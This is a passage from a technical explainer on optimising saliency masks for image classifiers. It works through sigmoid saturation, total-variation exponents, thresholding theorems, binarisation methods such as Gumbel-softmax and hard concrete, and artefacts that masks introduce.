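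In general, finding the best corner is as hard as the original subset problem, because the two have the same minimum. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the smallest set of inputs that fixes a classifier's decision with a given probability. They showed that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better approximation to the size of that set than keeping every input does.

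### What the sigmoid adds

Everything so far concerns where the optimum lies. The way a method computes the mask also affects where training stops. Many maskers, including the one that Phang and colleagues use, end in a sigmoid, m = 1/(1 + e^−z). Its derivative is m(1 − m), so in the linear case the slope of the loss with respect to z is

(λ − g) · m(1 − m)

The extra factor is 0.25 at m = 0.5, about 0.01 at m = 0.99 and about 0.001 at m = 0.999. It shrinks to zero as m approaches 0 or 1, so a value that gets close to either tends to stay there.

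The same factor slows the approach to the extremes. For the pixel with g = 0.9 and λ = 0.4, plain gradient descent applied directly to z, with a learning rate of 1 and a start at m = 0.5, takes roughly 27 steps to reach m = 0.9, about 220 to reach 0.99 and about 2,000 to reach 0.999. The sigmoid slows movement both towards and away from the extremes, rather than pulling values towards them.

The sigmoid slows the pixel's return if the rest of the mask later changes so that the pixel is no longer worth keeping. Suppose a second pixel with the same evidence has become visible, and the push on the first is now equally strong in the opposite direction. The first pixel needs about another 220 steps to return from 0.99 to 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi's method, as Chang and colleagues describe it, adjusts the mask values directly and clips them to the range from 0 to 1. With the same learning rate, it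 would bring a value from 1 back to 0.5 in a single step.

The effect is weaker in real training. Phang and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so partly offsets the shrinking factor. A masker also computes z from weights shared across all pixels and images, so what it learns from other pixels or images can change a pixel's z.

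Adding a sigmoid doesn't move an optimum that lies between 0 and 1. For the response 2m − m², the loss is still flat at m = 0.8, because the sigmoid multiplies the slope by m(1 − m), and the slope there is zero. A value that starts near 0.5 will settle at 0.8 with or without a sigmoid, but with one, a value that starts at 0.9999 may still be close to 1 when training ends, because m(1 − m) is tiny there.

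*AutoAdversary* (2022) reports an example of this freezing. The method searches for a small set of pixels that fool a classifier when altered, and it computes its mask as the sigmoid of α times a learned number. The mask stays soft if α is too small, but if α is too large, the initial values of these numbers fix the choice of pixels before training begins, so the method in effect picks pixels at random.

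With α = 1 and an initial number of 0.1, the mask value is 0.52 and changes at a rate of 0.25 with respect to that number. With α = 100, the mask value is 0.99995 and the rate is about 0.005. The second mask is nearly binary before the classifier has influenced it.

A frozen mask can be told from an optimal one by its slopes, but not by a histogram, since both masks have values piled up at 0 and 1. Without a TV term, a pixel near 1 belongs there only if its slope g is at least λ, and a pixel near 0 only if its slope is at most λ. A pixel at 0.99 with a slope well below λ is there because training has not moved it. Resetting it to 0.5 and continuing the optimisation would show where it goes.

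## Does total variation sharpen a mask or blur its edges?

The area penalty acts on each pixel separately, whereas total variation (TV) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. TV's effect on edges depends on the exponent applied to those differences. With exponent 1, TV penalises gradual and sharp edges equally, so the other terms in the loss determine which kind forms. With exponents 2 and 3, which the best-known saliency papers use, TV penalises gradual edges less than sharp ones.

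### The cost of an edge

Take a row of pixels that crosses the border of a kept region. If the mask value rises from 0 to 1 in k equal steps, each step is 1/k, and with exponent β the TV cost of the row is

k · (1/k)^β = k^(1−β)

This is 1 for exponent 1 whatever k is, 1/k for exponent 2 and 1/k² for exponent 3.

| Exponent | One step (k = 1) | Four steps (k = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
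| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The larger exponents probably came from work on image reconstruction. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used TV to rebuild images from a network's internal activations. An exponent of 1 left isolated spikes, partly because a sharp change adds the least penalty when it is concentrated around a short boundary. An exponent of 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports the same trade-off for exponents 1.5 and 2. Sharp changes around short boundaries are defects in a reconstructed photograph but desirable in a mask that marks a region.

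The rest of the loss is often lower with a sharp edge. Suppose the score is linear and the TV weight λ₂ is 0.4. Raising a mask value from 0 to 1 lowers the rest of the loss by 0.1 for a pixel inside the region and raises it by 0.1 for a pixel outside. A four-step edge centred on the border puts three pixels at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which adds 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.1 to the loss compared with a sharp edge. With TV included, a sharp edge adds 0.4 for every exponent. The gradual edge adds 0.5 with exponent 1, 0.2 with exponent 2 and 0.125 with exponent 3, so the sharp edge has the lower loss only with exponent 1 in this example.

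With exponent 2, the best width grows roughly as the square root of the ratio of the TV weight λ₂ to the strength of the evidence (0.1 in this example). Quadrupling the TV weight doubles the width, as does making the evidence a quarter as strong. A wide grey border may therefore reflect the TV weight more than any graded response in the classifier.

### Why any cut-off works with exponent 1

For exponent 1 and a linear score, thresholding an optimal soft mask gives an equally good binary mask at almost any cut-off. Write c_i = λ₁ − g_i for the area penalty on pixel i minus its contribution to the score. The loss is

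L(m) = Σ c_i · m_i + λ₂ · Σ |m_i − m_j|

where the second sum covers all pairs of neighbouring pixels. For a cut-off t between 0 and 1, let m^t be the binary mask that is 1 wherever m exceeds t.

A pixel at 0.7 is 1 in m^t for 70% of the cut-offs, so its average over all cut-offs is 0.7. If its neighbour is at 0.4, the two pixels differ in m^t only when t lies between 0.4 and 0.7. They then differ by 1, so their average difference is 0.3, the same as in the soft mask. Since both sums in the loss equal their averages over the cut-offs,

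L(m) = ∫₀¹ L(m^t) dt

If m is optimal, no binary mask has a lower loss than m. The losses of the thresholded masks m^t average exactly L(m), so none of them can have a higher loss either, except at cut-offs t too few to affect the average. On a pixel grid there are no such exceptions, because m^t changes only at the finitely many values that occur in m.

The step for neighbouring pixels is a discrete version of the coarea formula, by which the TV of an image is the perimeter of the thresholded region, averaged over all cut-offs. Chan, Esedoḡlu and Nikolova used the formula to prove this theorem for image segmentation in *Algorithms for Finding Global Minimizers of Image Segmentation and Denoising Models* (2004; journal version 2006). In their problem, c_i measures which of two fixed shades of grey better matches pixel i, and the aim is to divide the image into two regions with a short border.

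The four pixels from the previous section, with c = (−0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.35), illustrate the averaging. Placed in a row, the soft mask (1, 0.7, 0.4, 0) has a loss of −0.53 + λ₂. Cut-offs below 0.4 turn it into (1, 1, 1, 0), with a loss of −0.5 + λ₂. Cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.7 give (1, 1, 0, 0), with a loss of −0.6 + λ₂, and higher cut-offs give (1, 0, 0, 0), with a loss of −0.5 + λ₂. These ranges cover 40%, 30% and 30% of the possible cut-offs, and the three losses weighted by those shares average −0.53 + λ₂, which is the soft mask's loss. The soft mask is not optimal, because (1, 1, 0, 0) has a lower loss.

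It also follows that an optimal mask can have values between zero and one only if several binary masks tie for the lowest loss. If only one binary mask has the lowest loss, thresholding the optimal mask at any cut-off must produce it, so the optimal mask was already binary.

The proof fails when the exponent is 2. Neighbours at 0.7 and 0.4 have a TV penalty of 0.3² = 0.09, but their thresholded versions have a penalty of 0.3 when averaged over thresholds, so thresholding raises the average penalty.

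Chan and colleagues also plotted the values during gradient descent. In both tests, many values lay between 0 and 1 at intermediate stages, but the final result was nearly binary. In the segmentation test, the values gathered around 0.04 and 0.97 rather than 0 and 1 because the program used a smoothed version of the limits. Cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.8 gave losses between 17.65 and 17.71, compared with about 112 for a plain disc in the middle of the image.

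Mask values between zero and one help the search even when the answer is binary. In one of their examples, a black-and-white image contains a disc of radius 1.5, and the loss is the perimeter of the kept region plus the area that differs from the original. Keeping the disc gives a loss of 9.4, and removing it gives 7.1. Gradually shrinking the disc first raises the loss to 10.2, so a search that moves the border in small steps gets stuck. Fading the whole disc evenly lowers the loss steadily from 9.4 to 7.1.

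### What remains true for a neural network

A network's score for a soft mask is generally not the average of its scores for the thresholded masks, so the theorem does not apply directly. But with exponent 1, an optimal soft mask is also optimal for a simplified loss that replaces the score with its linear approximation at that mask, and the theorem applies to this loss. A thresholded mask is therefore worse than the soft one by exactly the amount its actual score falls short of the linear prediction.

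That shortfall is probably small if nearly all the mask values are already close to 0 or 1, because thresholding then changes little, but it can be large otherwise. For the single pixel with score 2m − m² and λ₁ = 0.4, the best mask value was 0.8, with a loss of −0.64. A cut-off of 0.5 turns it into 1, with a loss of −0.6, but a cut-off of 0.9 turns it into 0, with a loss of 0. The straight line gives −0.64 in both cases.

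### The settings in saliency papers

Fong and Vedaldi's default settings, an exponent of 3, a TV weight of 0.01 and an area weight of 0.0001, strongly favour gradual edges. Where a fully deleted region meets background that has no effect on the score, a sharp edge adds 0.01 to the loss for each row of the 28 × 28 grid that crosses it. An edge spread over seven cells of background, a quarter of the grid's width, adds 0.01/49, or about 0.0002, in TV and 0.0003 in area, which together are a twentieth of the sharp edge's penalty.

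Dabkowski and Gal blamed the blurriness of such masks on the large TV penalty needed to prevent artefacts. The exponent probably also contributes, since with an exponent of 1 and the same weights, the sharp edge would be penalized less. Dabkowski and Gal's own masker uses squared differences, as do Chang and colleagues' FIDO and the maskers of Phang and colleagues.

Exponent 1, which uses absolute differences, is less common. Suhail and colleagues use it, as do *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* and *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025). *SSplain* explains a classifier that grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, from images of retinal blood vessels.

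| Work | TV exponent | TV weight | Mask grid before enlargement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 3 | 0.01 | 28 × 28 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 2 | 10 | 56 × 56 |
| Chang and colleagues | 2 | 0.01 | 56 × 56 |
| Phang and colleagues | 2 | 0 to 0.05 | 56 × 56 or coarser |
| Sunger and colleagues | 1 | 0.00001 | full size |
| Trędowicz and colleagues | no TV | none | full size |

The weights are not comparable across rows because the papers scale their terms differently. Dabkowski and Gal's published formula sums the squared differences over all pixels but averages the mask values. A weight of 10 on that sum would overwhelm the classifier's terms and flatten the mask. Their masks are sharp, so their program presumably averages the squared differences too.

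Within a single paper, the ratio of the area weight to the TV weight is more informative. Phang and colleagues searched area weights from 1 to 30 and TV weights from 0 to 0.05. If both terms use the same scale, a sharp edge adds at most 0.05 per row to the loss, while a single background pixel at 0.5 adds at least 0.5 through the area term. Squaring the differences penalises gradual edges less than sharp ones, but at these weights the effect is too small to matter wherever the area penalty applies. This may be why most of their masks were bimodal despite the squaring.

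### Specks and flat interiors

TV penalties with larger exponents still suppress scattered specks. Suhail and colleagues observe that an area penalty alone often leaves isolated specks, and they add TV to get connected regions.

Suppose one pixel's evidence exceeds the area penalty by 0.1, while for each of its four neighbours the penalty exceeds the evidence by 0.1. Without TV, the pixel goes to 1 and its neighbours to 0. With λ₂ = 0.4 and exponent 1, TV adds a penalty of 1.6 per unit of the pixel's mask value, far more than the gain of 0.1, so the pixel goes to 0 too. It falls only to 0.03 with exponent 2 and 0.14 with exponent 3, because squaring or cubing a small difference leaves almost no penalty. In the reverse case, a one-pixel hole in a kept region fills to 1, 0.97 and 0.86 with exponents 1, 2 and 3.

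Inside a region, TV is zero when neighbouring pixels are equal, whether they are all at 0.4 or all at 1, so the area penalty and the score can move the whole interior together. Suppose making each pixel in a 20 × 20 square visible lowers the loss by 0.1. Raising the square from 0 to 1 then lowers the loss by 40. With exponent 2 and the four-step edge from the earlier example, TV adds 0.2 at each of the 80 places where a row or column crosses the border, or 16 in total. The loss keeps falling as the interior rises to 1, so the mask ends up with a white interior and a grey border.

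An extra penalty on middle values can offset the tendency of squared differences to favor gradual edges. Chan and colleagues describe an established segmentation technique that adds ε times the squared slope of the mask to 1/ε times m²(1 − m)². Widening the border lowers the first term but raises the second. For a straight edge, the best profile is a sigmoid whose width is proportional to ε, and the total penalty per unit of border length is 1/3 for every ε. When ε is small, the combined penalty is therefore approximately proportional to the perimeter, which exponent 1 measures directly.

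### Coarse grids and blurred masks

Enlarging a coarse mask can create grey borders even if every value on the coarse grid is 0 or 1. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge their grid eightfold and then blur it with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The blur alone turns a sharp edge into a band about 13 pixels wide with values between 0.1 and 0.9. A disc that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image contains about 2,500 pixels, and the band around its edge would contain about 2,300. Optimisation cannot remove this band, because the method blurs the mask before applying it to the image.

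The blur also lowers the peak value of small regions. If one cell of the coarse grid is at 1 and the rest are at 0, its 8 × 8 block peaks at about 0.33 after blurring. Coarse grids and blur therefore suppress specks as a TV term would, and they also soften the edges of larger regions.

The width of a mask's borders also depends on whether the sigmoid is applied before or after the grid is enlarged. Suppose two neighbouring cells have sigmoid inputs of −6 and 6, and the method enlarges the grid fourfold by linear interpolation. Applying the sigmoid before interpolating gives about 0.13, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.87 between the cells, while applying it afterwards gives 0.01, 0.18, 0.82 and 0.99. Phang and colleagues enlarge before the sigmoid, which should keep their borders narrower if the enlargement interpolates. FIDO enlarges its grid of probabilities by bilinear interpolation, so its grey borders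 consist of pixels that appear in some random draws and not in others.

SEAMS (Trędowicz et al.) optimises a full-size mask without TV or blur, so it avoids all of these sources of grey borders. The transition region that remains in its masks must come from the rest of the method, such as the classifier's response to faded pixels or the random shifts and rotations that SEAMS applies to the masked image.

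### Ablations of the TV term

Few papers include an ablation of total variation (TV), which removes or varies the TV term to see what it contributes. The published results mostly concern artefacts and test scores instead of the share of middle values in the mask.

The supplementary material for *SSplain* compares versions with and without the TV term, and with and without a limit that allows at most half of the vessel pixels to have non-zero mask values. The experiment used 100 retinal images and two ranking tests, which add or remove pixels in the order of their mask values and measure the classifier's accuracy. A third measure was the size of the largest connected piece of vessel among the pixels added so far.

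The version with both parts did best on all three measures. The improvement in connectedness is expected because TV rewards it directly, so the accuracy results are better evidence that TV helped. But the experiment only compares no TV with TV at a weight of 0.00001, and ranking tests cannot show whether TV made the edges sharper.

These masks also show that exponent 1 doesn't guarantee a binary result. Sunger and colleagues use the positive mask values to rank pixels, which would be pointless if they were all 1. The optimisation starts from the image's brightness and runs for 50 rounds. Starting from a uniform mask gave less sparse and less smooth results, even after 400 rounds. The masks therefore depend on where the search begins, whereas the thresholding theorem applies only to optimal masks.

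Chang and colleagues show example FIDO masks at four TV strengths. More TV removed more artefacts, but the strongest settings risked erasing real evidence too. In a separate comparison without TV, they varied the coarseness of the grid. Coarser grids also reduced artefacts, especially when the fill was a plain average colour. They chose a 56 × 56 grid as a compromise between detail and clean masks.

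Phang and colleagues tried six TV weights for each training objective but published a histogram only for the weight they selected. They selected 0.05 for preservation with a fixed classifier, and 0 for the objective that rewards uncertainty about the rest of the image, with continually trained classifiers. The objective and the classifier's training also differ between these histograms, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of TV.

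## How are masks made binary on purpose?

Neither the area penalty nor total variation guarantees a binary mask, so some methods add a step that drives the values to 0 and 1 or never allow middle values. Some of these methods produce a binary final mask, although the classifier still receives faded pixels during the search. Others give the classifier binary or nearly binary masks but return a soft map.

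### Sorting the mask values

Fong and colleagues fix the area of the mask in advance instead of penalising it. They also want the final mask to be close to binary. Limiting the sum of the values does not ensure this, because a uniform grey mask can meet the limit. Counting the values near 1 would rule that mask out, but it would require choosing a threshold for "near".

Their solution is to sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a target vector r, which contains the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

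R(m) = Σ (sorted(m)ᵢ − rᵢ)²

For the five-pixel mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.4) and an area of 40%, the calculation is:

| | | | | | |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted value | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The penalty is 0.38. It would be 1.2 for a mask that is 0.4 everywhere, and it is zero only for a binary mask with exactly two ones. Gradient descent changes the two pixels furthest from their targets the most, lowering the 0.4 and raising the 0.6.

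The current order of the pixels therefore determines which pixels' values rise, and a wrong order is hard to correct. Before a removed pixel can overtake a kept one, their values must be equal, and at that point the pair contributes at least 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to R. If λ is the weight on R, descent will swap the two pixels only if the classifier's score rises by more than 0.5λ on the way.

Fong and colleagues start λ at 300 and double it after one third and two thirds of the 1,600 steps, which makes it easier for pixels to change order early on. When they mask a network's internal channels instead of pixels, λ starts at 0 and reaches 1,500 halfway through. They argue that λ needs no tuning, because any sufficiently large value enforces the area constraint. The best mask does meet the constraint for any such value, but λ can still affect which mask the search reaches.

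The masks must also be smooth, and ordinary smoothing would undo some of this work. The method therefore replaces the usual weighted average with a max-convolution:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is a coarse mask, and the kernel k is 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. For the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and the kernel (0.5, 1, 0.5), a weighted average gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), while the max-convolution gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0). Fong and colleagues prove that a 1 in the coarse mask stays a 1, and that the smoothed mask never changes faster than the kernel does.

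The second guarantee means a grey border always remains. The smoothed row has a penalty of 0.5 for a target area of 20%, even though the coarse row is exactly binary. The actual program also replaces the maximum with an average that gives far more weight to larger values, because a true maximum passes a gradient to only one coarse value at a time. With the published setting, 1 and 0.9 combine to about 0.99.

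To explain one image, the method runs the search once for each of six mask areas and picks the smallest mask whose class score at least matches the original image's. Fong and colleagues conclude that no smaller mask would reach that score. This holds only if each search found the best mask for its area, and they tried only six areas. They did find that the score rose consistently with area, up to the chosen area, in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images.

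### Drawing masks at random

FIDO, the method of Chang and colleagues, gives each pixel a probability θ of being kept and draws binary masks from these probabilities. The masks are binary partly because a generative model fills in the missing pixels from the rest of the image and needs to know which ones are missing. Chang and colleagues also argue that random draws explore the space of binary masks widely, whereas optimising a single soft mask only searches near its current values.

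Each round of FIDO draws a batch of masks, fills in the removed pixels, computes the classifier's log-odds for the resulting images, and adjusts the probabilities. FIDO runs 300 rounds, which takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor. In *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021) applied FIDO to handwritten digits with eight masks per batch. The preservation formula that Chang and colleagues printed penalises removed pixels, which would favour keeping the whole image, so anyone reimplementing FIDO should check the area penalty.

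Gradient descent cannot adjust θ through an ordinary random draw. A slight change in θ usually leaves the result at 0 or 1, so the derivative is zero. FIDO uses a differentiable stand-in that two groups published independently: Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. For a single pixel, the formula is

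X = σ( [ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + ln(U/(1 − U))] / τ )

where σ is the sigmoid, U is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature. As τ approaches 0, the sigmoid turns into a step and X into an ordinary 0/1 draw. FIDO uses τ = 0.1. The table shows three draws for a pixel with θ = 0.6, along with the slope, which is how fast X changes with the log-odds of θ.

| U | X at τ = 1 | Slope at τ = 1 | X at τ = 0.1 | Slope at τ = 0.1 |
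| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

About 79% of draws for this pixel fall between 0.1 and 0.9 at τ = 1, compared with about 11% at τ = 0.1. At both temperatures, 60% of draws round to 1, which matches a general result that Maddison and colleagues state. They also show that the distribution has no peak between 0 and 1 when τ is at most 1. With Gaussian noise instead, the density would fall to zero at 0 and 1 at any temperature, so any peak would lie between them.

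The slopes show that at τ = 0.1, the few draws that land in the middle supply most of the gradient. The gradient therefore varies a lot from batch to batch, which is the disadvantage of a low temperature. Jang and colleagues describe this trade-off and usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

As Popescu and colleagues describe FIDO, the classifier receives X itself rather than its rounded value, so some pixels are still faded during the search. The faded share falls to about 2% among pixels with θ = 0.95.

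FIDO returns the probabilities θ, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Drawing masks at random favours values of 0 or 1 when every pixel has its own probability, but FIDO's coarse grid and smoothness penalty weaken this effect. When Chang and colleagues need a definite region, they take the pixels with θ above 0.5. These pixels form the most probable single mask if the draws are independent.

### Biased gradients

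The Concrete gradient is correct on average for the relaxed problem, in which pixels can be slightly faded, but biased for the problem with true 0/1 draws. The levelling response 2m − m² illustrates the size of the bias. With true draws, the average score is θ, so its slope with respect to θ is 1. At θ = 0.5, the Concrete gradient averages 0.67 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1. FIDO's low temperature keeps the bias small in this example but makes the gradients noisier.

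The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax rounds X before the classifier receives it but computes the gradient as if it had not been rounded. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), which learns masks over a network's weights, writes this as

b = stop(1[X > 0.5] − X) + X

where 1[X > 0.5] is 1 if X exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "stop" tells the program to treat the bracket as a constant when it computes derivatives. The value of b is exactly 0 or 1, and its derivative is that of X. In the middle row of the table, at τ = 0.1, the classifier would receive 0 instead of 0.30, and the slope would still be 2.1.

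The classifier then never receives a faded pixel, but the gradient still depends on how the classifier would respond to one. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a low temperature gives this estimator low bias and high variance. Some bias remains even as τ approaches 0. For a single pixel, the estimate tends towards the average of the score's slopes at m = 0 and m = 1, whereas the correct value is the difference between the scores at those two points.

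For 2m − m², the slopes at m = 0 and m = 1 are 2 and 0, and their average of 1 is correct. If the score instead rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 until the pixel is 30% visible and then stays flat, the slopes are 3.3 and 0, and the estimate is 1.7 instead of 1. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 at 30%, both slopes are zero, so the method gets no gradient from a pixel that fully determines the prediction.

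Jang and colleagues compared these estimators on a generative model of handwritten digits with binary internal variables. The loss was 105.0 with the ordinary relaxation and 111.5 with the straight-through version, where lower is better. An unbiased method, which needs the score of each draw but not its derivative, reached 112.2. Its variance grows with the number of variables, and a 56 × 56 mask has 3,136. The ranking may differ for saliency masks, which the experiment did not test.

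### Exact zeros and ones

A Concrete draw can come very close to 0 or 1 but never reaches either. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, needed exact zeros because they wanted to remove parts of a network and skip the corresponding computation. They also rejected the straight-through approach because of its biased gradients. Their hard concrete distribution stretches X beyond the permitted range and clips it:

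z = clip(1.2 · X − 0.1, 0, 1)

Any X below 1/12 becomes exactly 0, and any X above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. At τ = 0.1, the three draws in the table become 0, 0.26 and 1. Louizos and colleagues plot an example with θ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, where about half of all draws are exactly 0 or 1.

The distribution also has a simple formula for the probability that a value is not zero, so a method can penalise the expected number of visible pixels instead of the sum of the mask values. Fading a pixel without removing it then does not reduce the penalty. However, clipped draws contribute no gradient through the score, so it can update the parameters only through unclipped ones.

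After training, Louizos and colleagues replace the random draw with a fixed value, clip(1.2 · θ − 0.1, 0, 1). This value is 1 if θ is at least 0.917, 0 if θ is at most 0.083, and fractional otherwise. A pixel with θ = 0.6 would get 0.62, so even a method built to produce exact zeros and ones can end with a soft mask.

### Penalties on middle values

A simpler approach keeps the soft mask and penalizes middle values, for example with Suhail and colleagues' m − m². *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) uses the binary entropy of each mask value as the penalty. The method applies to graph neural networks, whose input is a set of nodes joined by links, such as a molecule, and its mask has one value per link.

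Ying and colleagues want an explanation to be a smaller graph, in which each link is either present or absent. In principle, they average the prediction over many random graphs, but in practice they run the network once on the average mask. Their argument justifies this shortcut only under a convexity assumption that neural networks do not meet. They report that the method still finds good solutions when they add a penalty that encourages discrete values. That makes sense, because if every mask value is close to 0 or 1, nearly all the random graphs are the same, and the shortcut gives almost the same prediction as averaging over them.

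Such a penalty can remove middle values that come from the classifier's response. When the response was 2m − m² and the area weight λ was 0.4, the best mask value was 0.8. Adding the penalty μ · m(1 − m) with μ of at least 0.4 moves it to 1.

The same penalty can also freeze an early mistake. With a linear score, the slope of the loss for a pixel that contributes g is

λ − g + μ(1 − 2m)

The last term pushes values below 0.5 down and values above 0.5 up, whatever the pixel contains. Take λ = 0.4, μ = 0.5 and a pixel that helps the classifier only when another part of the object is visible. Early in the search that part is hidden, so g is 0.1 and the pixel's value falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Then the other part appears and g rises to 0.5. Because g now exceeds λ, the value would rise to 1 without the last term. With it, the slope at 0.2 is +0.2, so the value keeps falling to 0. It would rise only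 if it were already above 0.4.

Pixels with strong evidence can still recover from low values. If g rose to 0.9 instead, the value would recover from any point above 0. But if μ is larger than the gap between g and λ for every pixel, every binary mask is a local minimum, including masks unrelated to the prediction. An entropy penalty makes recovery even harder, because its slope grows without limit near 0 and 1. With the same weights, a pixel at 0.01 would need g above about 2.7 for its value to rise, compared with about 0.9 for m(1 − m). Introducing the penalty late in the search, or raising its weight gradually, should reduce the risk of getting stuck at a poor mask.

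A weak penalty can leave masks soft. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out that GNNExplainer's masks remain soft despite the entropy term. In GNNExplainer, Ying and colleagues remove the low values with a cut-off at the end.

The m(1 − m) penalty is still used outside saliency. In *Timestep-Aware Block Masking for Efficient Diffusion Model Inference*, He, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine it with an L1 penalty to choose which blocks of an image generator to run at each step. They need binary values because a block cannot be half run, and they use a cut-off of 0.5. They decided against Gumbel-softmax because its draws become nearly uniform as the temperature rises, which introduces bias, and because they could not control its variance directly. The bias is a problem at high temperatures, not at a setting like FIDO's 0.1, but the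 variance is a real difficulty at low temperatures.

### Searching without a relaxation

The remaining option is to test binary masks directly. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) do this for graph neural networks in *ZORRO* because they consider binary masks less ambiguous and easier to understand. Their algorithm adds nodes and node features, such as the words in a document, to a selection until the prediction is stable enough. It measures stability by replacing everything outside the selection with random values 100 times and counting how often the predicted class stays the same.

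The algorithm first tests every node and every feature separately and ranks them. It starts with the best one, then repeatedly tests the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining features, and adds whichever helps most. It stops when the prediction stays the same for more than a chosen share of the replacements, either 85% or 98%.

This greedy search needs no gradients, but it can miss the smallest set of patches that reaches the target score. For example, suppose an image has three patches and the target is 0.9. Patch A alone scores 0.6, B or C alone scores 0.5, A with either of them scores 0.8, and B and C together score 1. The search picks A first because it is the best single patch, and then needs both B and C to reach the target. Because it never removes a patch, it ends with all three, although B and C would be enough.

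Funke and colleagues' stopping rule also depends on a noisy estimate. With the target set to 98%, the average stability in their results is only 96% or 97% for every network and dataset they tested. The search probably tends to stop when a lucky set of replacements puts the estimate above the target.

The same procedure would take a lot of computation for images. On a 28 × 28 grid, ranking the cells with 100 random fills each would take 78,400 runs of the classifier, and building a mask of 39 cells (5% of the grid) would take another 38,000. Fong and colleagues' six searches take 9,600 steps in total, though each step also computes a gradient. Tree search, which explores many possible sequences of removals, can be even slower. Funke and colleagues could run one such method, SubgraphX, only on their small synthetic dataset.

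A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and logical conditions, can find a minimal mask, at least for a tiny network. In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) encoded a digit classifier with a single hidden layer of 32 units and asked for the fewest pixels that preserve its prediction. With an hour per image, the solver succeeded on 34 of 100 images according to the appendix, or 41 according to the main text. The appendix lists no solution for any of the 19 images of a 0 or a 3.

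To handle ImageNet photographs, Sahoo and colleagues give the solver only the first layer of the network. They use derivatives to estimate which 3,000 first-layer neurons matter most to the prediction, then look for the fewest 4 × 4 blocks of pixels that keep all of these neurons active. The resulting masks cover 17.7% of the image on average. Keeping every pixel connected to these neurons would cover 43.3%.

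These masks are minimal only for keeping the chosen neurons active. The solver does not check whether the whole network still makes the same prediction. Sahoo and colleagues consider this an advantage because a network's response to an unnatural masked image may be unreliable. They then score the kept pixels by the importance of the neurons connected to them, so the final saliency map is graded, not binary.

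## Can a mask change the prediction by its own values or shape?

Covering part of an image removes evidence the classifier could use, but it can also add evidence, which Dabkowski and Gal call introduced evidence. For example, painting a region plain green may suggest grass to the classifier and raise the score for giraffes. A soft mask can also introduce evidence by changing many pixels very slightly, and a binary mask can do so through the outline of the region it covers. In each case the score changes for a reason other than the loss of the covered pixels, so the mask doesn't accurately show what the classifier depends on.

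### Faint patterns in soft masks

Dabkowski and Gal illustrate the first problem with a photograph that a classifier confidently recognised as a tabby cat. They multiplied it by a mask that made tiny changes, almost invisible to a person, and the classifier no longer recognised the cat. The whole cat was still in the picture, so the mask doesn't show which parts the classifier needs.

The area penalty does little to prevent this. Under the deletion objective, fading every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 2% has the same area penalty, about 1,004, as removing 2% of the pixels completely. A 2% fade changes a pixel of brightness 200 to 196 with a black fill, or to 198.6 with a mid-grey fill of 128.

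An even fade only dims the image a little, but a patterned fade with the same area penalty can lower the predicted probability far more. Suppose half of the pixels (25,088) each raise the log-odds of "tabby cat" by 0.01 when fully visible, the other half each lower them by 0.01, and a constant brings the total log-odds to 5, a probability of 99.3%. Fading every pixel by 2% weakens both halves equally, so the log-odds stay at 5. Fading only the first half, by 4%, has the same area penalty but lowers the log-odds by 25,088 × 0.04 × 0.01, or about 10. The probability falls below 1%, although no pixel has moved more than 4% of the way to the fill.

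A binary mask could exploit the same cancellation by removing about 1,004 of the helpful pixels, with the same area penalty and the same effect on the score. But a thousand scattered dots are easy to see, and they are easier to suppress with total variation (TV) than a faint pattern is. If helpful and harmful pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, TV with exponent 1 is about 4,000 for either mask. The faint pattern's TV falls to 160 with exponent 2 and to about 6 with exponent 3, while the dots' TV stays at 4,000. The exponents that most saliency papers use are therefore weak against faint patterns.

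Fong and Vedaldi found both kinds of artefact in masks trained to suppress the classifier's top five predictions. One mask, trained with area and TV weights a tenth of the paper's defaults, formed fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another, trained with the default weights and a constant fill, left a pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. They found that constant and noise fills produce artefacts more easily than blur because those fills allow sharp colour contrasts.

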